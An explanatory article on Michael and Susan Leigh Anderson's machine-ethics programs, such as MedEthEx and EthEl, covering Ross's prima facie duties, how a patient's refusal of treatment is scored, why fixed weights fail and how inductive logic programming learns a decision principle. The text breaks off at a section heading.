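# Prima facie duty systems for medical and eldercare decisions

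## The duties and the systems built on them

Prima facie duty systems are computer programs that treat a medical or care decision as a conflict between moral duties and work out which duty should prevail. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built most of them from 2005 onwards, with several collaborators. Their work belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines ought to behave towards people. Some of the programs advise a health worker, and others control a robot that reminds elderly patients to take their medication.

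In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) consider a competent adult with an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses the drug because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. They conclude that the health worker should accept his refusal rather than try again to change his mind. Severe harm will probably follow, but he has freely made a decision about his own body, and on their view a health worker must respect such a decision even when she disagrees with it.

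The health worker has a duty to prevent harm to her patient and a duty to respect his choices, and here she cannot fulfil both. In this case, the duty to respect his choice outweighs the duty to prevent harm. But if he had refused the antibiotic because of a false rumour about its safety, she would have good reason to try again to persuade him.

### Ross's duties and the missing procedure

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) worked out the idea of a duty that can give way in *The Right and the Good* (1930). A prima facie duty is an obligation that holds unless a stronger obligation overrides it in the case at hand. Ross suggested seven, and allowed that the list might change:

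- fidelity: keep your promises and the agreements you have freely made;
- reparation: make amends for wrongs you have done;
- gratitude: return favours;
- justice: treat people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and their rights;
- beneficence: bring about as much good as you can;
- nonmaleficence: cause as little harm as you can;
- self-improvement: develop your own talents and abilities.

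Ross thought "prima facie" an unfortunate phrase because it means "at first sight", which suggests that the duty might vanish on a closer look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he meant that a fact about your situation, such as having made a promise, counts in favour of an act even when something else counts for more. You work out what you ought to do, all things considered, by weighing these considerations against each other. The entry credits him with five basic duties, leaving out justice and self-improvement.

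Ross developed the view against two rivals he thought too simple. Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, even to a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. The ideal utilitarians, Hastings Rashdall and G. E. Moore, recognised only one basic obligation, to produce the most good. Ross objected that people deciding whether to keep a promise think mostly about having made it, and much less about the good that keeping it would do.

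Ross did offer some rough guidance on weight. Nonmaleficence is weightier than beneficence, so only a large benefit can justify harming someone. Fidelity, reparation and gratitude generally outweigh the duty to promote the general good. But these are tendencies, and according to the online summary *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, no ranking of the duties applies to every situation. Ross deliberately avoided a ranking without exceptions because it would have brought back the kind of rule he rejected in Kant. He also denied that anyone can simply deduce the right act from principles, so people have to examine each case and use their judgment.

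The Andersons saw this as a defect, and repairing it was one of their main reasons for going into machine ethics, along with keeping increasingly autonomous machines from doing harm and making ethical theory more precise. Their *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) gives an everyday example. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend calls to say that her car has broken down and she needs a ride, and she reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity supports helping your parents, gratitude supports helping your friend, and beneficence supports helping either. Ross would have you consult your intuition. The Andersons reply that you may have none, that someone else's may differ from yours, and that people tend to stress whichever duty lets them do what they wanted to do anyway. Instructing a machine to use its intuition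 would not help it either.

Anderson and colleagues put the complaint more formally. They ask four things of an ethical theory that is meant to guide action:

- consistency: the theory never makes one act, in one set of circumstances, both right and wrong;
- completeness: it gives an answer in any dilemma a person might face;
- practicality: people can actually follow it;
- agreement with intuition: its verdicts match those of expert ethicists.

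They argue that without a decision procedure, Ross's theory can fail all four criteria. It is inconsistent because one duty can make an act right while another makes it wrong. It is incomplete and impractical because it yields no single answer. It can also license acts that any ethicist would condemn, because a person can rationalise almost anything by declaring the convenient duty the most important.

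The charge of inconsistency seems unfair to Ross. On his account a prima facie duty is a consideration for or against an act, and two considerations can favour different acts without contradicting each other, as price and quality can when someone is choosing a car. The charges of incompleteness and impracticality are harder to answer, at least for someone who has to program a machine.

Hedonistic act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Anderson and colleagues grant that the theory is consistent and complete and can be made practical. But most ethicists reject it because it can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five. So the Andersons wanted a theory that had several duties, like Ross's, but still gave a definite answer, as utilitarianism does.

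### Reflective equilibrium by machine

They took their method from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose "Outline for a Decision Procedure for Ethics" appeared in 1951. The method, which he later named reflective equilibrium, moves back and forth between general principles and verdicts on particular cases. You start with cases in which you are confident of the right answer and look for a principle that explains those answers. Then you try the principle on new cases and revise it where it gives an answer that seems plainly wrong, repeating this until the principle and the verdicts fit.

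The Andersons collect dilemmas in which prima facie duties conflict but ethicists agree on what to do. From the ethicists' verdicts, a machine-learning program derives a general rule, which the Andersons call a decision principle. They test the rule on further cases and refine it when its verdicts differ from those of the ethicists.

A computer is useful here because it can keep track of the cases. A rule for conflicting duties has to hold across many combinations of duties, and an action may satisfy or violate each duty strongly or weakly. A person who reasons through such cases one at a time can easily adopt a rule that fits the current case but contradicts an earlier verdict. The program stores every earlier case and, when a new one contradicts the rule, revises the rule to fit them all.

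The Andersons' procedure is narrower than Rawls's in one respect, because it revises only the principle and keeps the ethicists' verdicts fixed. In Rawls's developed method, someone who finds a principle compelling may also decide that an earlier verdict was a mistake. Anderson and colleagues accept the consequence that their system can learn a principle only as far as the experts agree. Anderson and Anderson are more hopeful about the disputed cases. They think that spelling out the features of a dilemma, and how strongly each is present, may settle some disagreements between ethicists and will at least show exactly what the remaining ones are about.

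### Why they began with medicine

Seven duties would have made a large first experiment. The Andersons chose a smaller set, from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Beauchamp and Childress treat four principles as prima facie duties. Three of them appear on Ross's list:

- respect for autonomy: do not interfere with a patient's own informed choices;
- nonmaleficence: do not harm the patient (the Andersons' systems also count harm that someone could have prevented);
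- beneficence: promote the patient's welfare;
- justice: treat patients fairly, and share out care and its burdens fairly.

These duties routinely conflict in practice. Compost Collective's textbook *Health Care Ethics* (2025) gives the example of chemotherapy, which damages the body. Nonmaleficence would forbid it if it were an absolute rule. Most people think the chance of a cure matters more, so here beneficence overrides nonmaleficence.

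Respect for autonomy is the newest of the duties and reflects medicine's move away from expecting patients to comply with whatever the doctor decided. The antibiotic case is difficult mostly because it is hard to know how much respect a given refusal calls for. Following a standard account in bioethics, Anderson and colleagues call a patient's decision fully autonomous when it meets three conditions. First, the patient sufficiently understands his medical situation and what will probably happen without treatment. Second, he is sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money, and third, he is sufficiently free of inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values that will probably change over time.

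They give five reasons for starting with biomedical ethics. There are four duties to handle instead of seven, and only three in the refusal dilemma, since they left justice for later work. Health workers will usually have the facts needed to judge whether a duty is at stake and how seriously. Biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do. The need for advice was growing because new research was raising new dilemmas and the baby boomers were approaching old age. Finally, one member of the team already had a background in the subject.

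Of these, agreement matters most, because the program learns from the ethicists' verdicts. Anderson and Anderson write that doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital ethics boards had urgent problems to solve, so people argued over a great many specific cases and gradually came to agree. Compost Collective confirm that the four principles are still the main tools in much of bioethics, but they also report considerable criticism. Some postcolonial and feminist writers see the stress on individual autonomy as distinctly Western, since in some cultures a family or an elder shares in the decision or makes it. Other critics find the principles too abstract to guide anyone.

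Even the antibiotic case is less settled than the Andersons suggest. A stock example in bioethics courses is the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion. Compost Collective note that some ethicists consider such religious beliefs irrational and think they can impair a patient's capacity to consent. On that view, the physician should reason with the patient before accepting the refusal, which is close to the option the Andersons call trying again. Feminist scholars reply that what looks irrational to a physician depends heavily on context and culture, and may be important to the patient. The Andersons' verdict is probably still the majority view, but their program treats it as a fixed answer and includes no record of the disagreement.

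### The systems in order

Eight systems make up the line of work. The first three advised a person, and robots that act for themselves came afterwards.

- **JEREMY (2005)**, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, advised its user which action would probably produce the most net pleasure, by adding up the user's own estimates.
- **W.D. (2005)**, named after Ross, advised its user which action did best on Ross's seven duties taken together, by giving each duty a weight.
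- **MedEthEx (2005–2006)**, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, presented as a prototype, advised health workers whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again.
- **EthEl (2007–2008)**, the subject of a symposium paper by Anderson and Anderson (2008), in *ETHEL*, decided for itself when to remind a patient about medication and when to alert an overseer, the doctor or carer responsible.
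- **The Nao demonstration (2010)** put those same decisions into a small humanoid robot, which acted on them by walking to the patient, bringing the medication and e-mailing the overseer if necessary.
- **GenEth (2014)** neither acted nor advised on patients: it helped ethicists work out which duties matter in a new domain, and derive a decision principle for it.
- **The later eldercare robot (2018)**, which Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describe both in simulation and as a physical machine, chose for itself among all its actions, from recharging its battery to warning a patient who had stopped moving.
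- **METHAD (2022)**, the work of a different group, advises on whether to go ahead with a treatment in a wider range of hospital cases, using the same medical principles but a different method.

The Nao demonstration drew the most public attention. Anderson and Anderson wrote in *Robot Be Good* (*Scientific American*, 2010) that it was, to their knowledge, the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. The claim is modest, since the robot could choose among only a few options.

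### Why an adviser came first

Anderson and colleagues always meant to end with machines that follow ethical principles themselves, but they gave four practical reasons for building advisers first. An adviser can serve a select group of people in limited circumstances, which keeps the task small. The public will probably accept it more readily, because a human still decides whether to follow the advice and so remains the only moral agent involved. Its user can supply the facts it needs, whereas a machine acting on its own would have to gather them, which is a hard problem throughout artificial intelligence. Where ethicists disagree on an answer, an adviser can leave the decision to the user.

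EthEl appeared about a year after the prototype of the adviser, MedEthEx. It used the decision principle that MedEthEx had learned, but replaced the option of trying again with alerting the overseer. The small scope was easy to keep in the robot. Getting the facts was harder, so the Andersons had the overseer enter them beforehand: when the patient should take the drug, how much harm could follow from missing it, how much good the drug could do, and how long it would take for the harm to be felt and the good to be lost.

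No person judges whether such a robot's advice is sound before it reaches the patient. The Andersons therefore proposed a stricter limit for machines that act alone, in both *Robot Be Good* and the 2009 article: the machine should not make the decision where ethicists have not reached a consensus on how to behave.

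## Scoring a patient's refusal and weighing the duties

MedEthEx advises on a single kind of dilemma, in which a health worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult and he has refused it. She can accept his refusal as final or try again to change his mind, but she may never treat him against his will. If she presses a patient who understands his situation and has decided freely, she fails to respect his autonomy, but if she gives in too easily, he may suffer because of a misunderstanding she could have cleared up.

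The program considers three of the four duties: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. It leaves out justice, which hardly comes up when the only question is whether one patient will take a treatment already on offer. Anderson and colleagues were also unsure how well their method would work for justice, because people in other areas of ethics disagree about what is just and the team did not yet know whether bioethicists agreed.

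### What each score means

Each of the two actions gets a duty score on each duty, a whole number from −2 to +2, for how far it violates or satisfies that duty. Anderson and colleagues gave every number a specific meaning for this dilemma:

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | This action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented | The other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life a great deal | Not used |
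| −1 | This action will probably lead to some harm that someone could have prevented | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The health worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| 0 | This action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will probably improve it | Not used |
| +1 | This action will probably prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | She accepts a refusal that she believes is not fully autonomous |
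| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm | This action will probably improve it a great deal | She accepts a refusal that she believes is fully autonomous |

The autonomy score is never 0, because these cases always involve the patient's right to choose. It is never −2 either, because nobody forces the treatment on him.

Accepting a patient's refusal and trying again get opposite scores on nonmaleficence and beneficence, so one judgment about harm (none, some or severe) sets both nonmaleficence scores, and one judgment about benefit (none, some or a great deal) sets both beneficence scores. If accepting the refusal will probably lead to severe harm, accepting scores −2 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores +2. If the treatment would have improved the patient's life somewhat, accepting scores −1 on beneficence and trying again scores +1. On autonomy, trying again always scores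 −1, and accepting scores +1 or +2, depending on whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

A case therefore consists of three judgments, with two possible answers about autonomy, three about harm and three about benefit. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible cases.

### The interview

MedEthEx works out the numbers from an interview, because health workers do not normally think of a duty as violated to degree −1. For each duty, Anderson and colleagues built a finite-state automaton, which works here like a flowchart. The user starts at one question, and each answer leads to another question, a score, or a request for more information. The questions reflect what ethicists know about this type of dilemma.

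The team's *MedEthEx* paper follows one patient through the interview. He has refused an antibiotic that would probably prevent complications from his illness, though the complications are unlikely to be severe. Like the patient with the deadly infection, he has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. The health worker answers questions on five matters:

1. Does he understand what will probably happen if he goes without the drug? She believes that he does. If she were unsure, she might have to go back and talk to him.
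2. Is anyone or anything outside him forcing the decision? No, his reasons are his own.
3. Does something within him constrain the decision, such as a value that will probably change? No, since he has held these beliefs for a long time.
4. How much harm will probably follow if he goes without the drug? Some, but not severe harm.
5. How much would the drug probably improve his quality of life? Somewhat.

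The first three answers indicate that the refusal is fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +2 on autonomy. An unfavourable answer to any of them would have reduced that score to +1. Based on the last two answers, accepting scores −1 on both nonmaleficence and beneficence. Trying again scores +1 on nonmaleficence, +1 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. MedEthEx then applies its learned decision principle to these scores and advises the health worker to accept the refusal.

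The user never chooses a number or compares duties, but she must make several judgments about another person's mind, and the program accepts them all without checking.

### Four cases with agreed answers

To train MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues scored four of the 18 cases and supplied the right action for each. They took these answers from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book on deciding for patients who cannot decide for themselves, and from their own ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus.

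In the first case, the patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic, and the health worker should accept the refusal. In the second, a patient has a virus that must run its course, and the medication could only relieve some of his symptoms. He refuses it because of false rumours that it is unsafe, so his decision is not fully autonomous. But Anderson and colleagues think the drug would do too little good to justify trying to change his mind.

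The third patient has incurable cancer. More chemotherapy would give him a few extra months, relatively free of pain, but he refuses it because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. The health worker should try again to change his mind, because without treatment the patient will die sooner and lose time he might later wish he had had.

The fourth patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him, and his career and social life have suffered. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he has come to think that being an outcast is his lot in life. His doctor is convinced that he refuses because he is depressed and that the operation could transform his life. Here too the right action is to try again.

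In the table below, each set of three numbers gives nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Case | Accept | Try again | Right action | Duty differences in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Symptom relief, false rumour | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy, denial | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
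| 4. Facial surgery, depression | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The last column gives the duty differences, which are the right action's score on each duty minus the wrong action's score. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores +2, so the difference is −4. A negative number means the duty favours the wrong action. Harm and lost benefit both count heavily against accepting this refusal, and respect for autonomy has to outweigh the two together.

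The second and fourth cases differ only in how much good the treatment would do, and this difference reverses the verdict. When a refusal is not fully autonomous and no harm is expected, pressing the patient is justified if the lost benefit is large but not if it is small.

### Adding up pleasure and adding up duties

The simplest way to turn scores into a decision is to add them. The Andersons' first two programs both did this.

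JEREMY's user described each action, named the people it would affect, and estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person and how likely it was. JEREMY scored pleasure on a five-level scale from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and converted "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not very likely" to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplied each person's pleasure score by its likelihood, added up the results for each action, and recommended the action with the highest total, or presented both if two tied.

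Suppose you must choose between cleaning your parents' gutters, as you promised, and driving a stranded friend to whom you owe a favour. You think clean gutters would very probably please each of your parents somewhat, and your friend would very probably be somewhat unhappy without her ride. Cleaning the gutters then scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8. You also think the ride would very probably delight your friend, and leaving the gutters is somewhat likely to make each of your parents somewhat unhappy. Driving her scores 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, so JEREMY would recommend cleaning the gutters.

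The two scores are close. If you judged that your friend would be very unhappy without the ride, the score for the gutters would drop to zero and JEREMY would recommend driving her. JEREMY counts the promise and the favour only for the pleasure they produce, which was Ross's objection to utilitarianism.

Anderson and colleagues still thought a program had some advantages over a person in following the theory. It does the arithmetic where people tend to guess, it can be impartial, and an ideal version could consider every possible action. Their later work kept the idea that a duty score combines how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects.

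According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, users of W.D. scored each possible action on each of Ross's seven duties. The program multiplied each score by that duty's weight, added the results, and chose the action with the highest total. The survey dates W.D. to 2004, and Machine Ethics, the Andersons' project website, lists JEREMY under a 2004 workshop. The symposium paper that describes both programs followed in 2005.

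The gutters example involves only three duties. Suppose you score cleaning the gutters at +2 on fidelity, −1 on gratitude and +1 on beneficence, and driving your friend at −1, +2 and +1. With equal weights, both actions total 2. If fidelity has a weight of 1.5, cleaning the gutters scores higher, by 3 to 1.5. If gratitude has the extra weight instead, the totals are reversed. The sum gives a definite answer, but it depends on weights that Ross never supplied. A programmer can tell from his remark that nonmaleficence is weightier than beneficence which weight should be larger, but not by how much.

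A programmer could set the weights using cases with agreed answers. Whenever the program chose the wrong action, the programmer would raise the weights of the duties that favoured the right one and lower the others, repeating this until every verdict was correct. But the process can end only if some set of weights fits all the cases.

Published accounts disagree about which of the Andersons' programs used weights. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) write that W.D. used inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that finds logical rules covering all positive examples and no negative ones. They also write that MedEthEx and EthEl choose the action with the greatest weighted sum. This appears to be wrong about MedEthEx, because Anderson and colleagues explicitly rejected fixed weights in their own account of the program. They argued that weights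 cannot express how the duties relate to one another.

### Why no fixed weights fit the four cases

Anderson and colleagues did not prove this claim in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, but their four training cases are enough for a short proof. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Multiply each duty difference in favour of the right action by its weight and add the results. For the right action to win, the total must be greater than zero:

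- Case 1 (antibiotic): −4n − 4b + 3a > 0, so n + b must be less than 0.75a.
- Case 2 (symptom relief): −2b + 2a > 0, so b must be less than a.
- Case 3 (chemotherapy): 2n + 2b − 2a > 0, so n + b must be greater than a.
- Case 4 (facial surgery): 4b − 2a > 0, so b must be greater than 0.5a.

Cases 2 and 4 together require b to be between a/2 and a, which is possible only if a is positive. Case 1 then requires n + b to be less than 3a/4, and case 3 requires it to be greater than a. Both conditions cannot hold when a is positive, so no fixed weights give the right answer in all four cases. The proof does not assume that the weights are positive or whole numbers.

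The judgments about the chemotherapy and antibiotic cases conflict. For the chemotherapy patient, some harm and some lost benefit together outweigh respect for his refusal. For the antibiotic patient, the differences in harm and benefit are twice as large, but the difference in autonomy rises only from 2 to 3. If harm and benefit outweigh autonomy in the first case, they must outweigh it by more in the second, yet ethicists think the antibiotic patient's refusal should stand.

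### How far the proof depends on the scale

The proof takes the scores as given, but the scale for autonomy is open to question. Accepting a refusal scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, and there is no obvious reason why the gap should be a single point. The four verdicts suggest that it is much larger, since moderate harm is enough to override a refusal that is not fully autonomous, while a fully autonomous refusal is accepted even when it will probably lead to death.

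If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +6 and every other score stays the same, weights of 1.05 for nonmaleficence, 0.55 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy give the right verdict in all 18 cases. Neither this calculation nor the proof comes from the Andersons. The next table gives the combined weight of harm and benefit in favour of trying again. For example, some harm and some lost benefit give 2 × 1.05 + 2 × 0.55 = 3.20.

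| | No lost benefit | Some lost benefit | Large lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Some harm | 2.10 | 3.20 | 4.30 |
| Severe harm | 4.20 | 5.30 | 6.40 |

Respect for autonomy, by contrast, favours accepting the refusal, by 2 when it is not fully autonomous and by 7 when it is. Every total in the table is below 7, so the health worker should accept all nine fully autonomous refusals. Seven of the totals are above 2, so she should try again with seven of the nine patients whose refusals are less than fully autonomous. The exceptions are the two cases with no harm and little or no lost benefit. MedEthEx's learned principle gives the same answers.

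A score of +6 is also the lowest whole number that works for all 18 cases. Some harm alone must outweigh a refusal that is not fully autonomous, so n must exceed a. A large lost benefit alone must also outweigh such a refusal, so b must exceed half of a. Severe harm and a large lost benefit, with differences of 4 each, therefore weigh more than 6a together. The fully autonomous patient's refusal can prevail only if the autonomy difference is greater than 6. Trying again contributes one point of that difference, so accepting must score more than +5. A score of +4 would be enough for the four training cases alone.

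The Andersons were right that fixed weights fail on their scale, but their cases show only that a fully autonomous refusal has to count for far more than one that is not fully autonomous. A programmer can build that difference into the scores and keep fixed weights, or leave the scores alone and learn a rule that treats the two kinds of refusal differently. The Andersons chose to learn a rule because they did not want to assume in advance that the duties could be ranked, or even that preferences among actions were transitive (if one action is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third).

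The rule has one advantage over the adjusted weights. The score of +6 works only because the scale for harm stops at 2. If the scale included a 3 for an especially terrible harm, that harm and a large lost benefit would together weigh 8.5, and the health worker would have to press a patient whose refusal was fully autonomous. Under MedEthEx's principle, no amount of harm to the patient has that effect. Respect for autonomy began as a duty that other duties could override, but nothing in this dilemma overrides it once the refusal is fully autonomous. Many bioethicists would accept that for harm to the patient himself. It would be harder to accept if his infection could spread to other people, but nonmaleficence is defined in these scores only as avoiding harm to the patient.

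A later paper, *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), on an agent that uses principles of the same kind, still rejects fixed weights. The duties may differ in weight but do not form a weighted hierarchy, so the agent needs a principle to determine which duty or set of duties is paramount in its current situation. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit went back to weights. They start from a philosophical account in which reasons of different strengths determine whether an action is required, forbidden or permissible, and they learn the weights of those reasons from decided cases. On that approach, the full autonomy of a refusal could count as a separate reason with its own weight, which would have the same effect as raising the score to +6.

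### How the scoring can go wrong

The most important judgment is whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and the health worker must make it before weighing the duties. In seven of the nine possible combinations of harm and benefit, the advice depends entirely on that judgment. The religious patient with the mild complication and the chemotherapy patient have the same scores for harm and benefit and differ by only one point on autonomy, but the right answer is to accept one refusal and challenge the other. No decision principle can correct a health worker's mistake in scoring autonomy.

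It is also the hardest judgment to make. She can look up whether a drug prevents complications, but whether a patient "sufficiently" understands his situation, or is "sufficiently" free of irrational fear, depends on where she draws a line, and two careful health workers could draw it in different places. The dispute over religious refusals also affects this judgment. A health worker who considered the antibiotic patient's belief irrational could report an inner constraint, which would lower the score for accepting from +2 to +1. MedEthEx would then advise her to try again. That advice would appear to result from weighing the duties, but her view of his religion would have determined it.

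The scale also doesn't distinguish degrees below the line. A patient who believes a rumour and a patient who denies that he has cancer both score +1, although a health worker might correct the rumour in a minute and make no progress with the denial in a month. Trying again scores −1 whether it means one calm conversation or a week of pressure.

This makes the verdict on the rumour harder to defend. Anderson and colleagues would have the health worker accept the refusal because the medication would do so little good. But she could tell the patient that the rumour is false and leave the choice to him. That would hardly violate his autonomy, and would probably strengthen it, since a fully autonomous decision requires understanding. The dilemma doesn't include this option, so telling him counts as trying to change his mind.

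Harm and lost benefit are difficult to separate as well. In the chemotherapy case, Anderson and colleagues count dying sooner as a harm and missing a somewhat longer life as a lost benefit, so they count the same few months under both duties. In the antibiotic case, accepting the patient's refusal gets the lowest score on both duties because the patient would die.

In the second case, the verdict depends on how the health worker classifies the symptoms. Anderson and colleagues treat the relief that the patient forgoes as a small lost benefit, not a harm, and conclude that she should accept his refusal. But their definition of nonmaleficence includes preventable harm, and a week of symptoms that a drug would have relieved seems to qualify. If accepting the refusal scored −1 on nonmaleficence instead of 0, the advice would be to try again, because any harm is enough to justify that when a refusal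 is not fully autonomous.

They may have used the patient's present condition as the baseline. Without the drug, the virus patient, who is already ill and will recover anyway, ends up no worse off than he is now, while the cancer patient will get worse. Harm would then mean decline, and lost benefit would mean a missed improvement, which fits the nonmaleficence scores in all four cases. A user would need to know the baseline to score a new case the same way, but the definitions do not mention it.

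The mirrored scores also credit trying again with the full benefit of the treatment, as though the patient were certain to agree. Trying again earns +2 on nonmaleficence when it "will likely prevent severe harm", but another conversation prevents harm only if the patient changes his mind. A man who has refused medication all his life on religious grounds will probably refuse it again. This makes no difference in the antibiotic case, because the advice is to accept his refusal anyway. It could matter a good deal for the man who denies that he has cancer despite clear evidence, since he might keep refusing however often his doctor raised the subject.

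JEREMY had users enter how likely each result was separately from how good or bad it would be. MedEthEx's scores combine the two, and each describes something that will "likely" happen. A treatment that removes a one-in-twenty risk of death is hard to place on this scale because the harm is severe but unlikely. A health worker could reasonably enter no harm, some harm or severe harm. If the refusal were less than fully autonomous and the treatment offered little other benefit, entering no harm would lead MedEthEx to recommend accepting the refusal, while entering some or severe harm would lead it to recommend trying again.

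## Learning a principle from ethicists' judgments

MedEthEx's decision principle defines when one action is ethically preferable to another, a relation Anderson and colleagues call "supersedes". From a few scored cases with agreed answers, the program has to learn which differences in duty scores make an action preferable.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns the principle by searching for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. An ILP program chooses from a fixed set of candidate rules and can also use background knowledge (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, 2026).

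A decision principle in MedEthEx consists of one or more clauses, and an action supersedes another if it satisfies at least one of them. Each clause sets minimum duty differences for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. A duty difference is an integer from −4 to +4, so each minimum has nine possible values, and there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible clauses.

An ethicist supplies the positive examples through a training program, which asks her to describe two actions, rate how far each one satisfies or violates each duty, and choose the right one. In one positive example of "supersedes", a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds. The right action is to accept the refusal, and its duty ratings minus those of the other action are −4, −4 and +3 (nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order throughout).

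The program creates each negative example by swapping the two actions in a positive one, which reverses the signs. If accepting the refusal supersedes trying again, then trying again (+4, +4, −3) must not supersede accepting it. Without negative examples, the program would have nothing to learn, because a rule that made every action preferable to every other would cover all the positive examples.

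### Tightening a rule that accepts everything

That useless rule is where the learning starts. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the procedure in detail for a later program that learns in the same way:

1. Begin with one clause in which every minimum is as low as possible, so that it covers every example, positive and negative.
2. Raise the minimums until the clause no longer covers any negative example.
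3. If this leaves some positive example uncovered, add a new clause and raise its minimums until it covers at least one of the remaining positive examples and no negative one.
4. Stop when the clauses together cover every positive example.

The team's 2006 conference paper, *MedEthEx*, traces the first two of its five training cases. The first is a refusal that is not fully autonomous and will lead to harm, so the health worker should try again. Nonmaleficence favours trying again. In the swapped example it counts against the action, so the program can exclude that example by raising the minimum for nonmaleficence. The principle becomes:

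- the nonmaleficence difference is at least 1.

A health worker who followed this rule would challenge every refusal that would cause harm. The next training case is a fully autonomous refusal, which she should accept even though harm will follow. The rule gives the wrong answer because nonmaleficence favours trying again in this case too.

The program makes two changes. Trying again does worse than accepting by 3 points on autonomy when the refusal is fully autonomous, and by 2 points when it is not. Adding a minimum of −2 for autonomy therefore stops the rule from favouring trying again with this patient, but still lets it do so with the earlier one. To cover the right answer for the new patient, the program adds a separate clause. The principle is now:

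- the nonmaleficence difference is at least 1 and the autonomy difference is at least −2; or
- the autonomy difference is at least 3.

After two cases, the program has learned that the health worker should try again if harm will follow and the refusal is not fully autonomous, and should accept any fully autonomous refusal. This is most of its final rule. The two cases don't cover refusals that are not fully autonomous when no harm is likely.

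### The four clauses

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, the journal article of the same year, Anderson and colleagues used four training cases instead of five and ended with four clauses, one for each case. The names in this table are not theirs. "Any" means the minimum is −4, the lowest possible difference.

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Training case behind it | Cases it adds |
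|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | any | any | at least +3 | Life-saving antibiotic | 9 |
| Small losses | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | Symptom relief | 2 |
| Harm | at least +1 | any | at least −2 | Chemotherapy | 6 |
| Benefit | any | at least +3 | at least −2 | Facial surgery | 1 |

Each number in the table excludes a swapped training case. For example, the autonomy clause is meant to cover the antibiotic case, where the differences on nonmaleficence and beneficence are already as low as they can go. Raising either of those minimums would exclude the antibiotic case, so only the autonomy minimum can be raised to exclude the swapped cases. The swapped chemotherapy and facial surgery cases both have an autonomy difference of +2, so that minimum has to be +3.

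The harm clause's minimum of +1 on nonmaleficence excludes every swapped case except the antibiotic one, which has +4 on nonmaleficence but −3 on autonomy. An autonomy minimum of −2 excludes that case too. The benefit clause needs a minimum of +3 on beneficence because the swapped symptom-relief case has +2. As in the harm clause, the autonomy minimum excludes any swapped case that meets the other minimum but is too low on autonomy.

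The small-losses clause needs all three minimums. The one for nonmaleficence excludes the swapped chemotherapy case, the one for beneficence excludes the swapped facial surgery, and the one for autonomy excludes the other two swapped cases. Every minimum above −4 is exactly one point higher than the value in a swapped case it must exclude, so the program tightened each one only as far as necessary.

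To advise on a new patient, MedEthEx tests whether either action supersedes the other. For the religious patient with the mild complication, the differences in favour of accepting his refusal are −2, −2 and +3, which satisfy the autonomy clause. The differences in favour of trying again are +2, +2 and −3, and no clause allows an autonomy difference as low as −3. MedEthEx therefore advises the health worker to accept his refusal.

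As Anderson and colleagues word it, the whole principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Otherwise, she should accept it.

The clauses cover all 18 possible cases of the dilemma. The autonomy clause covers the nine fully autonomous refusals. The small-losses clause adds the two refusals that are not fully autonomous but that the health worker should still accept. The harm clause adds the six cases in which she should try again because some or severe harm will follow, and the benefit clause adds the one case with no harm but a large lost benefit. The clauses overlap. Counted separately, they cover 9, 4, 6 and 3 cases, respectively. No clause covers the wrong action in any of the 18 cases.

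### How much the training cases settle

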